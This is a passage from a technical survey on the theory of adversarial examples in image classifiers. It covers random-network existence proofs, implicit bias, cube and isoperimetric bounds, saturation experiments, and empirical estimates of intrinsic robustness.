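Other researchers proved that random networks do have adversarial examples, which sounds like the opposite result. Daniely and Shacham showed this in 2020 for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. In 2021 Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showed it for two-layer networks in general. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri then extended it to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another.

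All three proofs rely on a random network being almost linear near a typical input. For an input of Euclidean length √n, the argument of Bartlett and colleagues runs as follows:

1. With high probability, the score at the input is no larger than some constant.
2. The gradient of the score has at least some constant length.
3. The gradient barely changes within a fairly large ball around the input. Each ReLU that switches on or off does make it jump, but a short move switches only the few neurons whose inputs were already near zero, and together they have little effect.
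4. The score therefore falls almost in a straight line along the gradient, and a step whose length does not grow with n changes its sign.

The input has length √n and the perturbation has length of order 1, so their ratio is of order 1/√n. A single gradient step is enough to find the perturbation.

The constants depend on the number of layers, and the proof requires enormous networks. The input dimension and the width of the narrowest layer must both be at least (C·ℓ·ln N)^(240ℓ), where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, N the greatest width and C an unspecified constant. Even if C were 1, a network with one hidden layer would need more than 10⁷⁰⁰ input coordinates. The theorem doesn't cover networks of ordinary size, but they seem to behave in the same way, since De Palma and colleagues observed the predicted growth rates in their attacks from about n = 100.

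Some limit on depth is unavoidable because each random ReLU layer brings the images of different inputs closer together. Two perpendicular inputs are about 71 degrees apart after one wide layer and 60 degrees after two. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a random network with at least n³ layers, all of a suitable width, is so nearly constant that, with probability at least 0.9, it gives every input on the sphere the same label. It then has no decision boundary on the sphere, and so no adversarial examples there.

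### Convolutional networks and rotations

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, replaces the analysis of gradients with an isoperimetric theorem about rotations. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of an image, and each position holds a vector of c channels (three for a colour photograph). The proof works as follows:

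1. Rotate the vectors at all positions by the same random rotation. Gaussian weights look the same from every direction, so applying a random network to a fixed image is equivalent to applying a fixed network to a randomly rotated image.
2. The network gives some of the rotated images a positive score and others a negative one.
3. If neither group is too small, the isoperimetric theorem for rotations implies that almost all rotated images are close to both groups.
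4. The original image is therefore very likely to be close to an image with the other label.

Step 3 is easiest when the activation function is odd, meaning that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. If the network also has no biases, reversing the sign of every pixel reverses the sign of the score, so the two groups are equally large. Daniely's result for this case requires an even number of channels and a random first layer, but the later layers can have any width and depth. The nearly constant networks of Bartlett and colleagues don't contradict this result, because they use ReLU, which is not odd. For ReLU networks, Daniely requires a fixed depth and proves that each group contains at least about 1/ln c of the rotated images.

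The size of the change depends on the number of channels. A fully connected layer treats the whole image as one position, so c = n. With n = 3,072 and an odd activation, the theorem guarantees with 90% probability that a change of at most 18% of the image's length alters the label, unless the score is exactly zero. The theorem doesn't apply to a colour photograph entering a convolutional layer, because the photograph has three channels, an odd number. Even if it did apply, its bound would be more than twice the photograph's length. The ReLU version also assumes that the number of channels is large compared with the logarithm of the total number of coordinates. Daniely notes that his proof, unlike the earlier ones, does not provide an algorithm for finding the change. He also reports that Montanari and Wu have removed the restriction on widths for fully connected networks.

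### Whether the two kinds of result conflict

The guarantees and the existence theorems agree once the inputs have the same scale. For an input of length √n, De Palma and colleagues prove that the distance to the boundary is usually at least a constant, up to logarithmic factors, and Bartlett and colleagues prove that it is usually at most a constant. A distance of order 1 can be considered robust, because it does not shrink as n grows, or fragile, because it is only a 1/√n share of the input's length.

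The correlation function gives the constant itself for a very wide ReLU network without biases. If the scores have standard deviation 1, the slope in any one direction has variance 1/n, so the gradient has length about 1. Dividing the median absolute score by that length gives a median distance to the boundary of 0.67. A flat cut through the centre of the sphere has the same median distance, and by the isoperimetric theorem no even split of the sphere has a larger one. Random networks' boundaries are therefore hardly worse than the best possible one, and the networks are vulnerable to small Euclidean changes mainly because of the geometry of the sphere.

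One remark in the 2018 paper does conflict with the existence theorems. De Palma and colleagues suggest that both bit-flip theorems may carry over to continuous inputs on a sphere, with squared Euclidean distance replacing the number of flips. This gives the right growth rate for random changes, but it would put the nearest boundary point at a distance of about n^(1/4), which grows with n, whereas Bartlett and colleagues find a boundary at a bounded distance. The bit-flip proof counts the strings within a given number of flips, and an attacker who can also use the points between the corners of the cube has far more points to choose from.

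### Training that prefers a nearby boundary

A classifier that only needs to be robust around a small set of well-separated points can be much more robust than one that splits the whole sphere evenly, but ordinary training may not find it. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved this for two-layer ReLU networks in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. Their training set has m points of length √n in two classes, with every pair nearly perpendicular.

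A robust network exists for such data, with one neuron per example that switches on only near that example. If the examples are exactly perpendicular to one another, each is more than √n/4 from the boundary.

Gradient training tends towards a different solution. Earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky showed that once a network of this kind fits its training data, continued training with very small steps moves it towards a stationary point of the problem of minimizing the sum of squared weights while giving each example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This tendency to reach certain networks among the many that fit the data is called the implicit bias of the training method.

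For m = 1,000 perpendicular points with n = 3,072, half in each class, the network with one neuron per example keeps every point more than 13.8 from the boundary. But two ReLUs can also fit the data by computing the linear score w·x, where w is 1/n times the sum of the points, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). Every example then has a score of exactly +1 or −1. The length of w is √(m/n) = 0.57, so the boundary is only 1/0.57 = 1.75 away. The one-neuron-per-example network needs a sum of squared weights almost 900 times as large, which is why training does not produce it.

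Vardi and colleagues prove that every stationary point of this problem has the same weakness, whatever the network's width and initial weights. If each class contains at least a fixed share of the training examples, a change of order √(n/m) flips the label of every example. The same vector works for all of them, added for one class and subtracted for the other. Because this vector depends only on the training set, it also fools every other two-layer network this training could produce. When m is proportional to n, the vector's length is of order 1, while the robust network withstands changes of order √n.

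The theorem covers only the training examples, and its assumptions about them are strict. Even if the examples are perpendicular to each other, there can be at most about n/3 of them, and for random points on the sphere the limit is closer to √n. Vardi and colleagues relax this limit if few examples have a score of exactly 1 or −1. In their experiments, the same small change flipped the classification of almost all the examples even when the training set was much larger than n, and the network's width made no difference.

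*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs. Its data form clusters with Gaussian noise around centres that have length √n and are nearly perpendicular. The training set can be arbitrarily large, and the trained network classifies new points accurately. But a change much shorter than √n is enough to change the label the network gives a new point, while another two-layer network exists that withstands changes of order √n. The accuracy and the fragility both follow from the implicit bias, and wider networks have the same problem.

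For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072), Frei and colleagues' theorem covers only a few very tight clusters, because its exact condition limits the number of clusters according to n and the noise. With perpendicular centres and noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate, the condition doesn't allow even two clusters. If the standard deviation is 0.018, it allows nine. If the standard deviation is 1, which makes a cluster's width about equal to its centre's distance from the origin, n must be more than a million to allow two clusters.

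### Feature compression

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares a network with the most robust classifier for the same data. In the simplest case, the data are n random Gaussian points in n dimensions, each with its own class. The nearest-point rule, which assigns an input to the class of the closest point, tolerates any change of length up to about √(n/2). For n = 3,072, the smallest distance from any of the points to this rule's boundary is about 37. A linear network that gives each point a score of exactly 1 for its own class and 0 for every other class can be made to fail by a change whose length is typically 2. The ratio of the nearest-point rule's distance to the network's grows as √n.

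The weakness arises because each class's weight vector must give the other n − 1 points a score of exactly 0. The vector must therefore be perpendicular to all of them, which leaves only one direction. The component of the class's own point in that direction is a single Gaussian number, usually less than 1 in size, although the whole point has length about 55. The network thus bases its decision on a small part of what distinguishes the classes, which Gao and colleagues call feature compression, and an attacker only has to change that part.

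One linear layer with biases can implement the robust classifier, so linearity alone does not cause the gap. Choosing the nearest point xᵢ is the same as choosing the class with the highest xᵢ·x − ½‖xᵢ‖², which is a linear score plus a constant. The theorem shows that requiring scores of exactly 0 and 1 reduces robustness, although classification needs only the correct score to be the highest. Gao and colleagues assume such an exact fit without proving that training produces it.

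Gao and colleagues prove a further theorem for exponentially many points. They multiply each of the 2ⁿ strings of −1s and +1s by one random Gaussian matrix and label the result by the string's last bit. Points from different classes are at least a constant times √n apart, yet a perturbation of bounded length can fool a linear network whose scores exactly match the last bit. The theorem does not require nearly perpendicular data, but it still assumes an exact fit.

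For nonlinear networks, the argument holds only for very small changes, where the scores are approximately linear. Two classes' scores then depend only on the part of the change that lies in the plane of their gradients. If the gradients and the difference between the classes were independent random vectors, the part of the difference in that plane would be shorter than the whole difference by a factor of order √n. Training makes them dependent, because it adjusts the gradients to tell the classes apart. Gao and colleagues report that their predictions match experiments on trained networks, but the proofs don't establish that feature compression is the root cause of fragility in general.

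## How well the discrete cube models continuous inputs

Harper's theorem and the first results on random networks measure distance in whole bit flips, but a pixel can change by a single grey level. A bit string is a corner of the solid cube, so the two kinds of change can be compared on the same classifier. Every flip is also a permitted continuous change, so the distance to the boundary under continuous changes cannot exceed the distance under flips. An upper bound for flips, such as Harper's, therefore still holds when the coordinates of a bit string can vary continuously, though it may be far too high. A lower bound for flips may not hold.

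### One flip or many small steps

Suppose a linear classifier f(x) = w·x has n = 10,000 inputs, each −1 or +1. Its weights come from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, so w has length about 1 and the scores f(x) have standard deviation 1. A typical score is 0.8 away from zero.

Flipping one bit changes the score by twice that bit's weight. The most useful flip lowers the score by about 0.077 and the thirteenth by about 0.060, so an attacker needs 13 flips, as the random-network formula also predicts. Each flip moves one coordinate by 2, so the 13 flips together move the input a Euclidean distance of 2√13, or about 7.2. If the coordinates can vary freely, the flat-boundary formula gives a distance of 0.8.

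Part of that gap comes from the limits on the coordinates. A coordinate at +1 can only decrease, and for about half the coordinates, the only change allowed raises the score. The table therefore lists continuous changes that stay between −1 and +1 separately from changes without limits.

| Measure of change | Whole flips | Continuous, within limits | Continuous, no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 13 | 13 | 1 |
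| p = 1 | 26 | 24 | 20 |
| p = 2 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| p = ∞ | 2 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

For p = 0 and p = 1, the bit-string model is nearly exact if the limits on each coordinate apply. For p = 1, the smallest change that reaches the boundary moves the coordinates with the largest weights as far as the limits allow, which flips them, and only the last one can stop partway. The model overestimates the distance by a factor of six for p = 2 and by a factor of 100 for p = ∞.

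The Euclidean gap arises because a flip puts all its length into one coordinate. A change of length 2 lowers the score by at most about 0.08 if it flips a single bit, but by 1.4 if it is spread over every coordinate that can lower the score. The gap widens with n. At n = 1,000,000, the attacker needs 107 flips, which together have length 21, while the continuous distance within the limits is still 1.1.

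For strings of −1s and +1s, the squared Euclidean distance is four times the number of flips, a factor that De Palma and colleagues leave out. More importantly, this relation holds only between corners of the cube, and the nearest point on the decision boundary is usually not a corner.

### Which boundary is farthest away

In the discrete cube, typical inputs are much farther from the boundary of a majority vote than from the boundary of a classifier that reads one bit. In the solid cube, the one-bit classifier corresponds to cutting the cube in half at x₁ = ½, and the majority vote corresponds to cutting it in half perpendicular to the main diagonal, where the coordinates average ½. The table gives typical distances for n = 3,072 and uniformly random inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1.

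| Inputs and boundary | p = 0 | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit strings, one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bit strings, majority | 22 | 22 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Solid cube, one coordinate | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Solid cube, diagonal | 13 | 12.8 | 0.23 | 0.004 |

The diagonal cut is far harder to cross than the single-coordinate cut in both cubes when perturbations are measured by the number of coordinates changed or the sum of the changes. In the solid cube, this advantage disappears under Euclidean distance and reverses for p = ∞. Shifting every coordinate by about one grey level then crosses the diagonal cut, while crossing the other cut requires moving its single coordinate by 64 levels. The discrete cube doesn't show this reversal because every flip has size 1 for p = ∞.

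Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, use the same two cuts to show that robustness can differ even when the best achievable accuracy is the same. An invertible map can send the two halves of one cut to the two halves of the other, so a perfect classifier exists before and after the map is applied. At a budget of 8/255 per coordinate, an attacker defeats the one-coordinate classifier on 6.3% of inputs. For the diagonal cut, they prove that the attacker succeeds on a share of at least 1 − 1/(4nε²), or 91.7%. Their proof uses a variance of ¼ for each coordinate, which is correct for a random bit, but a uniform coordinate has variance 1/12. The bound is still valid, and the correct variance raises it to 97.2%. A Gaussian approximation suggests that the attacker succeeds on all but about two inputs in a billion.

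As with Euclidean distance, there is a near-tie in surface area. Hadwiger proved in 1972 that any boundary splitting the solid cube into equal halves has area at least 1. A cut across one coordinate attains this minimum, while the diagonal cut has area 1.38. *On the Isoperimetric Profile of the Hypercube* (Glaudo, 2023) extends Hadwiger's result to volumes close to one half, though how close may depend on n. Surface area in the solid cube thus behaves like the edge boundary of the discrete cube, which is also smallest for a single coordinate, and not like the vertex boundary, which governs the distance to an error.

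Surface area describes only very small expansions. The one-coordinate cut leaves more points out of reach than the diagonal cut up to a distance of about 0.43, and the diagonal cut leaves more beyond that. For example, 8% of points are more than 0.5 from the diagonal cut, but none are that far from the one-coordinate cut.

Small error regions show the same contrast between bits and continuous inputs. Among strings of 10,000 bits, the nearest error is 3.5 flips away on average if the errors are the strings in which seven particular bits are 1, and 121 flips away if they form a Hamming ball of the same size. In the solid cube, the mean Euclidean distance to the error region is about 0.5 if the errors are the points where seven particular coordinates all exceed ½, and about 0.67 if a diagonal cut separates off a region of similar volume. The shape of the error region therefore changes the mean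 distance by a factor of 35 for bits, but only by about a third for continuous inputs.

### The two general bounds

For an error rate of 1% and n = 3,072, Harper's theorem implies that half of all bit strings are within 65 flips of an error, a Euclidean distance of about 8. The corresponding bound for uniform inputs in the solid cube is 0.93. The Euclidean distance for bit strings grows as the fourth root of n, reaching 21 for inputs the size of an ImageNet photograph, but the bound for the solid cube does not change with n.

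Glaudo proved that the Gaussian inequality behind the 0.93 figure is exact for surface area in the cube only at volumes 0, ½ and 1. At every other volume, a gap remains however large n becomes. An error region of 1% therefore grows strictly faster than in the Gaussian calculation, so 0.93 is slightly too high.

The discrete and solid cubes agree much better when distance is measured by the number of changed coordinates. Shafahi and colleagues prove a bound of 117 coordinates for the solid cube. No proof could lower this below about 65, because a classifier can round every coordinate to 0 or 1 and then err exactly on a Hamming ball. For that classifier, about 65 coordinates of a typical input must change to cause an error, the same number as for a bit string.

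The same rounding classifier has poor robustness in Euclidean distance if inputs are uniform, because some coordinates are always close to ½ and a tiny change flips them. With a majority vote on 10,001 rounded coordinates, an attacker can flip the 40 that are easiest to change, and the total change has length about 0.015. If the inputs lie at the corners of the cube, each of the 40 coordinates has to move by ½, and the length is 3.2.

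### Talagrand's convex distance

Talagrand's inequality relates bit flips to Euclidean distance when the error region is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The inequality applies to independent coordinates with any distributions, so it covers both random bits and uniform pixels.

The inequality uses the convex distance d(x, A) from an input x to a set A. Each point y in A gives a string of n digits, with 1 where x and y differ and 0 where they agree. The convex distance is the Euclidean length of the shortest weighted average of these strings. For x = (0, 0) and A = {(1, 0), (0, 1)}, the strings are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their shortest weighted average is the midpoint (½, ½), so the convex distance is about 0.71, while the Hamming distance from x to A is 1.

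An equivalent definition lets an opponent assign a price to each coordinate, with the squares of the prices adding up to 1, and then asks for the cheapest route from x to A. An earlier inequality handled any one set of prices chosen in advance. Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, showed that a similar bound holds for all sets of prices at once, so the opponent may choose them after seeing x. In the form given by Ledoux (2019), in *Four Talagrand inequalities under the same umbrella*, the average of exp(d(x, A)²/4) over random inputs is at most 1/P(A), where P(A) is the probability of A. It follows that

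P(d(x, A) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/4) / P(A).

When P(A) = 0.01, Talagrand's inequality implies that at least half of all inputs have a convex distance of at most 4.6 from A. *Concentration of Measure Techniques and Applications* (2015) shows, by giving every coordinate a weight of 1/√n, that the convex distance is never less than the Hamming distance divided by √n. At least half of all inputs are therefore within 4.6√n flips of an error. For n = 3,072 this is 255 flips, about four times Harper's figure, so Talagrand's inequality gives a weaker bound on the number of flips.

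Its strength appears when A is convex and the coordinates lie between 0 and 1:

1. Take the shortest average of mark strings, and suppose its length is t.
2. Each string in that average belongs to some point of A. Average those points with the same weights, and call the result y.
3. Because A is convex, y lies in A.
4. In each coordinate, x differs from y by no more than the average mark there, since no single difference exceeds 1 and matching coordinates contribute nothing.
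5. The Euclidean distance from x to y is therefore at most t.

If a convex error region has probability 1%, half of all random bit strings lie within Euclidean distance 4.6 of it, whatever n is. The nearest point y in the region generally lies between the bit strings at the cube's corners, and the attacker reaches it by changing many coordinates slightly. When a diagonal cut bounds the error region and n = 3,072, a typical string is 65 flips from the nearest string in the region but only about 1.7 in Euclidean distance from the nearest point.

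The thesis *Concentration inequalities with exchangeable pairs* gives the version for all convex functions on the cube with Lipschitz constant 1. *On Dimension-dependent concentration for convex Lipschitz functions in product spaces* (2021) treats unbounded coordinates. A mark of 0 or 1 is too coarse for these, so the paper replaces each mark with the size of the difference.

Step 3 fails if the error region isn't convex. For example, the rounding classifier that errs on a Hamming ball can correctly classify the midpoint between two of its errors. For n = 150,528, reaching an error from a typical bit string requires moving 451 coordinates across ½, a change of length 10.6. This distance is more than twice the 4.6 that would hold for a convex region, and it grows with n.

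A neural network's error region is rarely convex, but for a ReLU network it consists of flat-sided convex pieces if the true label is constant on each piece. The inequality can then be applied to a single piece. If that piece has probability q, half of all inputs are within 2√ln(2/q) of it. For an error region with probability 1% divided into 1,000 equal pieces, this distance is 7.0, so the guarantee weakens slowly as the number of pieces grows. The inequality assumes independent coordinates, so it does not cover photographs.

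### Grey levels as bits

An image file is already a string of bits. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels stored in eight bits, for a total of 24,576 bits. If every string is equally likely, Harper's theorem applies exactly. At an error rate of 1%, half of all such images are within 182 bit flips of an error.

The number of flipped bits is a poor measure of how much the picture changes. Levels 127 and 128 are neighbours, but their binary codes, 01111111 and 10000000, differ in all eight bits, while levels 0 and 128 are half the range apart and differ in only one. A change of 182 bits can have any Euclidean length from about 0.02, if it moves 23 values by one level each, to about 7.2, if it flips the top two bits of 91 values. The guarantee of 182 flips is therefore much less informative than the solid cube's guarantee of 0.93.

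Other codes fix part of this problem. A reflected binary code, in which consecutive levels always differ in a single bit, removes the jump between 127 and 128 but still leaves black and white only one flip apart. A thermometer code writes level v as v ones followed by 255 − v zeros, so the number of differing bits equals the difference in grey levels. Summed over an image, this is exactly the p = 1 distance. But only 256 of the 2²⁵⁵ possible strings are valid codes, so a theorem about uniformly random strings no longer applies to images. Researchers also tried thermometer codes as a defence, and Shafahi and colleagues list them among the 2018 defences that an attack soon defeated.

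No code can make the number of differing bits equal the squared difference in levels. Going from level 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 would take one bit flip each, so levels 0 and 2 would differ in at most two bits, but their squared difference is 4.

Dai and Gifford's count of changed coordinates avoids the problem, but it measures only the p = 0 distance.

At the diagonal cut, rounding to 256 levels makes little difference to Euclidean distance for n = 3,072, because a typical input has to move by about one whole level in every coordinate anyway. For n = 150,528, the continuous change is only 0.15 of a level per coordinate. An attacker limited to whole levels has to move 15% of the coordinates by one level each, which raises the length from 0.23 to 0.59. With one bit per coordinate, the same restriction raises the length by a factor of about 22. Images with 256 levels are therefore much closer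 to the continuous model than to the binary one.

### When images are nearly binary

MNIST digits lie near the corners of the cube because most of their pixels are almost black or almost white, whereas CIFAR-10 photographs use the whole range. Ding and colleagues tested whether this difference explains why adversarial training works so much better on MNIST. They smoothed the digits to create more intermediate greys, and pushed the photographs' pixels towards 0 and 1, which they call saturation. People could still recognise the pictures. For each version, the researchers trained networks from scratch, with and without adversarial training, and attacked the adversarially trained ones with PGD. The permitted change per coordinate was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

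| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, strongest smoothing | 99.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 4 | 93.8% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 8 | 93.3% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 16 | 92.9% | 79.4% |
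| CIFAR-10, rounded to 0 or 1 | 80.3% | 79.7% |

Ordinary accuracy barely changes until the photographs lose most of their detail, but robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost doubles. Ding and colleagues conclude that robustness depends strongly on the distribution of the inputs, even when the task stays the same.

A simpler explanation for the binary versions is that rounding restores the original image exactly if every pixel is 0 or 1 and no pixel can change by as much as ½. An ordinarily trained network with a rounding step in front of it would have a robust accuracy of 98.5% on binary MNIST and 80.3% on binary CIFAR-10. Both figures would be exact, and both are slightly better than adversarial training achieved. The MNIST figure is also better than the certified result from Ding and colleagues, who used a provable training method and obtained a robust error of at most 3.00%.

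The same argument covers the strongly saturated photographs. Saturation at level s replaces a pixel x with

½ ± ½ · |2x − 1|^(2/s),

taking the plus sign for pixels above ½ and the minus sign for those below. At level 8, the two middle grey levels, 127 and 128, move to 0.375 and 0.625. An attacker limited to 8/255, or 0.031, cannot push any pixel across ½. Rounding followed by a network trained on binary images would therefore guarantee 80.3% at this level and every higher one. Adversarial training reached 78.1% at level 8 and stayed between 79% and 80% above it, about where the rounding defence would be. The networks may have learned something close to rounding, as Ford and colleagues suggested for an MNIST network that thresholds its pixels.

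The protection from rounding depends on how changes are measured. Rounding stops every change smaller than ½ per pixel or ½ in Euclidean length, but not an attacker who can flip a few pixels completely. It also works only if the rounded image can still be classified correctly, and on CIFAR-10 rounding lowers accuracy on unperturbed images by nearly 15 percentage points.

Ding and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. The first was that pixels at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which makes the volume of permitted changes about 2²⁹⁸⁸ times smaller around a binary photograph than around an original one. But when the researchers let the attack leave the pixel range, robust accuracy on binary CIFAR-10 fell only from 79.7% to 79.4%. The second was that saturation increases the distances between classes. To control for this, they moved the pixel values of binary digits towards mid-grey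 until the classes were as close together as in smoothed MNIST. Under attack, predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of these digits, compared with 89.6% of the smoothed digits. Rounding would produce this result, because even the pixels moved furthest, at about 0.1 and 0.9, are more than 0.3 from ½.

One of their theoretical comparisons is less convincing. They suggest that MNIST may be more robust because uniform data in a cube tolerate larger changes than uniform data in a ball of radius 1. At n = 3,072, their guarantees are Euclidean lengths of 0.5 for the cube and 0.09 for the ball. But a typical point is 16 from the centre of the cube and about 1 from the centre of the ball, so the ball's guarantee is three times as large relative to the size of the data.

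*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) proposes that adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther from inputs mainly in directions that leave the set of natural images, and hardly changes distances within that set. Changing a pixel of a binary image to an intermediate grey is a move in such a direction. No training image contains these greys, so a network can ignore small shifts in grey without losing accuracy. In ordinary photographs, a small shift in grey often produces another plausible photograph, so ignoring it may reduce accuracy.

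### Changing a few coordinates by a lot

A continuous input can also change class after far fewer coordinate changes than a bit string. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* that an attacker can move an input from any class to any other by changing about as many coordinates as there are classes. That number does not grow with n, whereas the isoperimetric bounds for p = 0 grow as √n.

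Their argument for a ReLU network with m classes follows a path:

1. Choose any input y in the target class, and draw a straight line from x to y. The network turns it into a path of class scores, made of straight segments.
2. Freeze all but m coordinates of x. Near any point, the network is then a linear map from m inputs to m scores, which usually has an inverse.
3. Use the inverse to adjust those m coordinates so that the scores follow the path.
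4. When a ReLU switches, recompute the inverse and continue until the scores equal those of y.

The search may change coordinates many times and by any amount, but it never changes more than m of them. This argument fails for Euclidean distance, because the small moves add up. At some ReLU boundaries, the new linear map sends the search back, and changing one extra coordinate lets it continue, so the prediction is m + 1 changed coordinates. Shamir and colleagues do not prove that the search always reaches its target, since it could take ever smaller steps towards a point partway there.

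The idea was tested on an MNIST network with one hidden layer by changing only the 11 pixels that vary most between training images. These changes could make the network classify a "7" as any of the nine other digits. In one detailed example, the altered "7" received the same ten scores as the target image to two decimal places. No solution was found with ten pixels.

In a version with flat boundaries, twenty random hyperplanes divide the space into about a million cells, one for each pattern of sides a point can lie on. With n = 250 there are 31,125 pairs of coordinates, and changing the two coordinates of a pair in every proportion reaches 40 patterns, which gives about 1.2 million routes in total. Because the routes overlap, they covered only about 35% of the patterns in the experiment, but coverage rises quickly as n grows.

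The argument assumes that coordinates can take any value, as Shamir and colleagues acknowledge. In the random linear classifier above, changing one coordinate is enough if it can move to −20, but 13 must change if coordinates cannot go below −1. The same assumption weakens the conclusion that adversarial training should make no difference to these examples, since training could push the required pixel values out of range. Counting changed coordinates in an unbounded input is therefore a different problem from counting flips, although both counts are called Hamming distance.

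### Binary features and text

For some inputs, the discrete cube is the input space. A malware detector may receive a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether a program requests a given permission, and an attacker cannot set a feature to a value in between. Diochnos and colleagues note that uniform bit strings also model many problems in learning theory directly. They acknowledge that their bounds do not cover images or speech. The bounds could still matter there if a smooth generator turned uniform random bits into natural data.

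The features of real programs are neither independent nor equally likely, so Harper's constants do not apply even to malware. Talagrand's inequality lets each feature have a different probability but still assumes that the features are independent.

Text is also discrete, but with a large alphabet instead of two values. A language model converts each token, a word or fragment of a word, into a list of numbers. An attack that adjusts those numbers continuously usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any token. A certificate that covers every small continuous change is still valid for text, because it covers any token whose numbers lie within the certified distance, but it may be much too conservative.

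Counting changed positions is a poor measure for text because writers insert and delete as well as substitute. Adding one letter at the start of a sentence shifts all the others, so nearly every position holds a different letter. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, so this insertion counts as 1. For two texts of equal length, edit distance is never more than the number of differing positions, so an attack that works with ten substitutions proves that the edit distance to the boundary is at most ten. A certificate against ten edits also covers ten substitutions, but the reverse is not true because a certificate against substitutions proves nothing about insertions.

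When inputs are discrete, very short distances to the decision boundary can be checked exactly. A text of 100 letters from a 26-letter alphabet has about 5,000 neighbours at one edit, so a researcher can run the classifier on all of them to determine whether the distance exceeds one. At two edits there are more than six million, and checking every text soon becomes impractical as the distance grows.

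Small changes to text are also more likely to change the true label than small changes to pixels. Inserting the single token "not" can reverse the meaning of a review, so work on text needs to either use the error-region criterion or allow only a list of edits that preserve meaning.

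## Whether real data force the boundary to be close

The isoperimetric theorems show that most inputs are close to an error when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, or follow a Gaussian distribution. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, so researchers have to use samples to test whether most photographs are also close to an error. They have measured how fast a set of real images grows when nearby images are added to it, how far apart the classes are, and whether the boundary is closer when images have more pixels.

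### Estimating concentration from samples

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned the isoperimetric question into a search. Given an error rate α and a permitted change ε, they look for the set that contains at least a share α of all images and whose expansion by ε contains as few images as possible. Under attack, a classifier with an error rate of α or more must err on at least as many images as this expansion contains. The highest robust accuracy such a classifier could reach is called the intrinsic robustness of the task.

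The search cannot cover every possible set, and it has only a finite sample of images to work with. It therefore runs as follows:

1. Choose a family of sets with simple shapes.
2. Among the members that contain at least a share α of the training images, look for the one whose expansion contains the fewest.
3. Count how many held-out images lie in that set and in its expansion.

The last step guards against overfitting. A flexible enough set can wind between the training images so that its expansion contains few of them but many new images. Mahloujifar and colleagues tried sets defined by a neural network, but the training and held-out results differed widely, so they used simpler shapes. For p = ∞, they drew boxes around dense clusters of similar images and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. For p = 2, they treated everything inside balls centred on training images as errors.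 They proved that the best set in each family approaches the true optimum if the number of shapes and the number of images grow together at suitable rates, but their search is not guaranteed to find the best set.

Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes with half-spaces. The flat-boundary formula gives the exact distance from any image to a half-space, and the expansion of a half-space is another half-space, so overfitting is much easier to control. They tested both methods on Gaussian data with 784 independent coordinates, where the right answer is known. For a set with probability 5% and changes of up to one standard deviation per coordinate, the smallest possible expansion has probability 25.95%. The half-space search found a set whose expansion has probability 26.4%, compared with 89.8% for the box search.

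### Estimated limits for image collections

The table shows the share of held-out images in the best set found, before and after its expansion. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Images and largest change per coordinate | Boxes, before and after | Half-spaces, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.2%, 7.2% | 1.3%, 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.7%, 8.1% | 5.1%, 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.9%, 18.1% | 5.2%, 6.3% |
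| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.3%, 28.8% | 5.2%, 7.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | 6.1%, 17.5% | 5.2%, 8.0% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 8.8%, 10.2% | 5.2%, 5.6% |

Trained networks do far worse than the estimated limits. Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their estimates with two networks that Madry and colleagues had trained against attacks in 2018. The CIFAR-10 network's error rate was 12.7% on unaltered images and 53.0% under attack at 8/255. For a set of boxes with a similar starting error rate, the same perturbation raised the rate to only 29.2%. The MNIST network's error rate under attack was 10.7%, close to the estimated limit of 8.3%, which suggested that it was nearly as robust as possible. However, the half-space estimate is only 1.8%, which suggests that much more robustness is possible. Even the best CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 tests had a robust accuracy of 67.8%, far below the 93.7% that the half-space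 estimate allows.

Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration of measure is not the only reason for adversarial examples. Prescott and colleagues went further and argued that concentration is not an important factor for these image collections.

A search restricted to boxes or half-spaces can miss the set with the smallest expansion, but this error would favour their conclusion, because the true limit on robust accuracy would be even higher than the estimate. Sampling error could make the estimate too high, but in the half-space results for CIFAR-10 it is only a few tenths of a percentage point.

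The p = ∞ estimates are weaker evidence about photographs than they seem, because pure noise would give similar ones. A classifier that erred on uniform noise only when one particular coordinate was below 0.05 would have an error rate of 5%. Changes of up to 8/255 in each coordinate would raise that to 8.1%, not much above the 6.3% for photographs.

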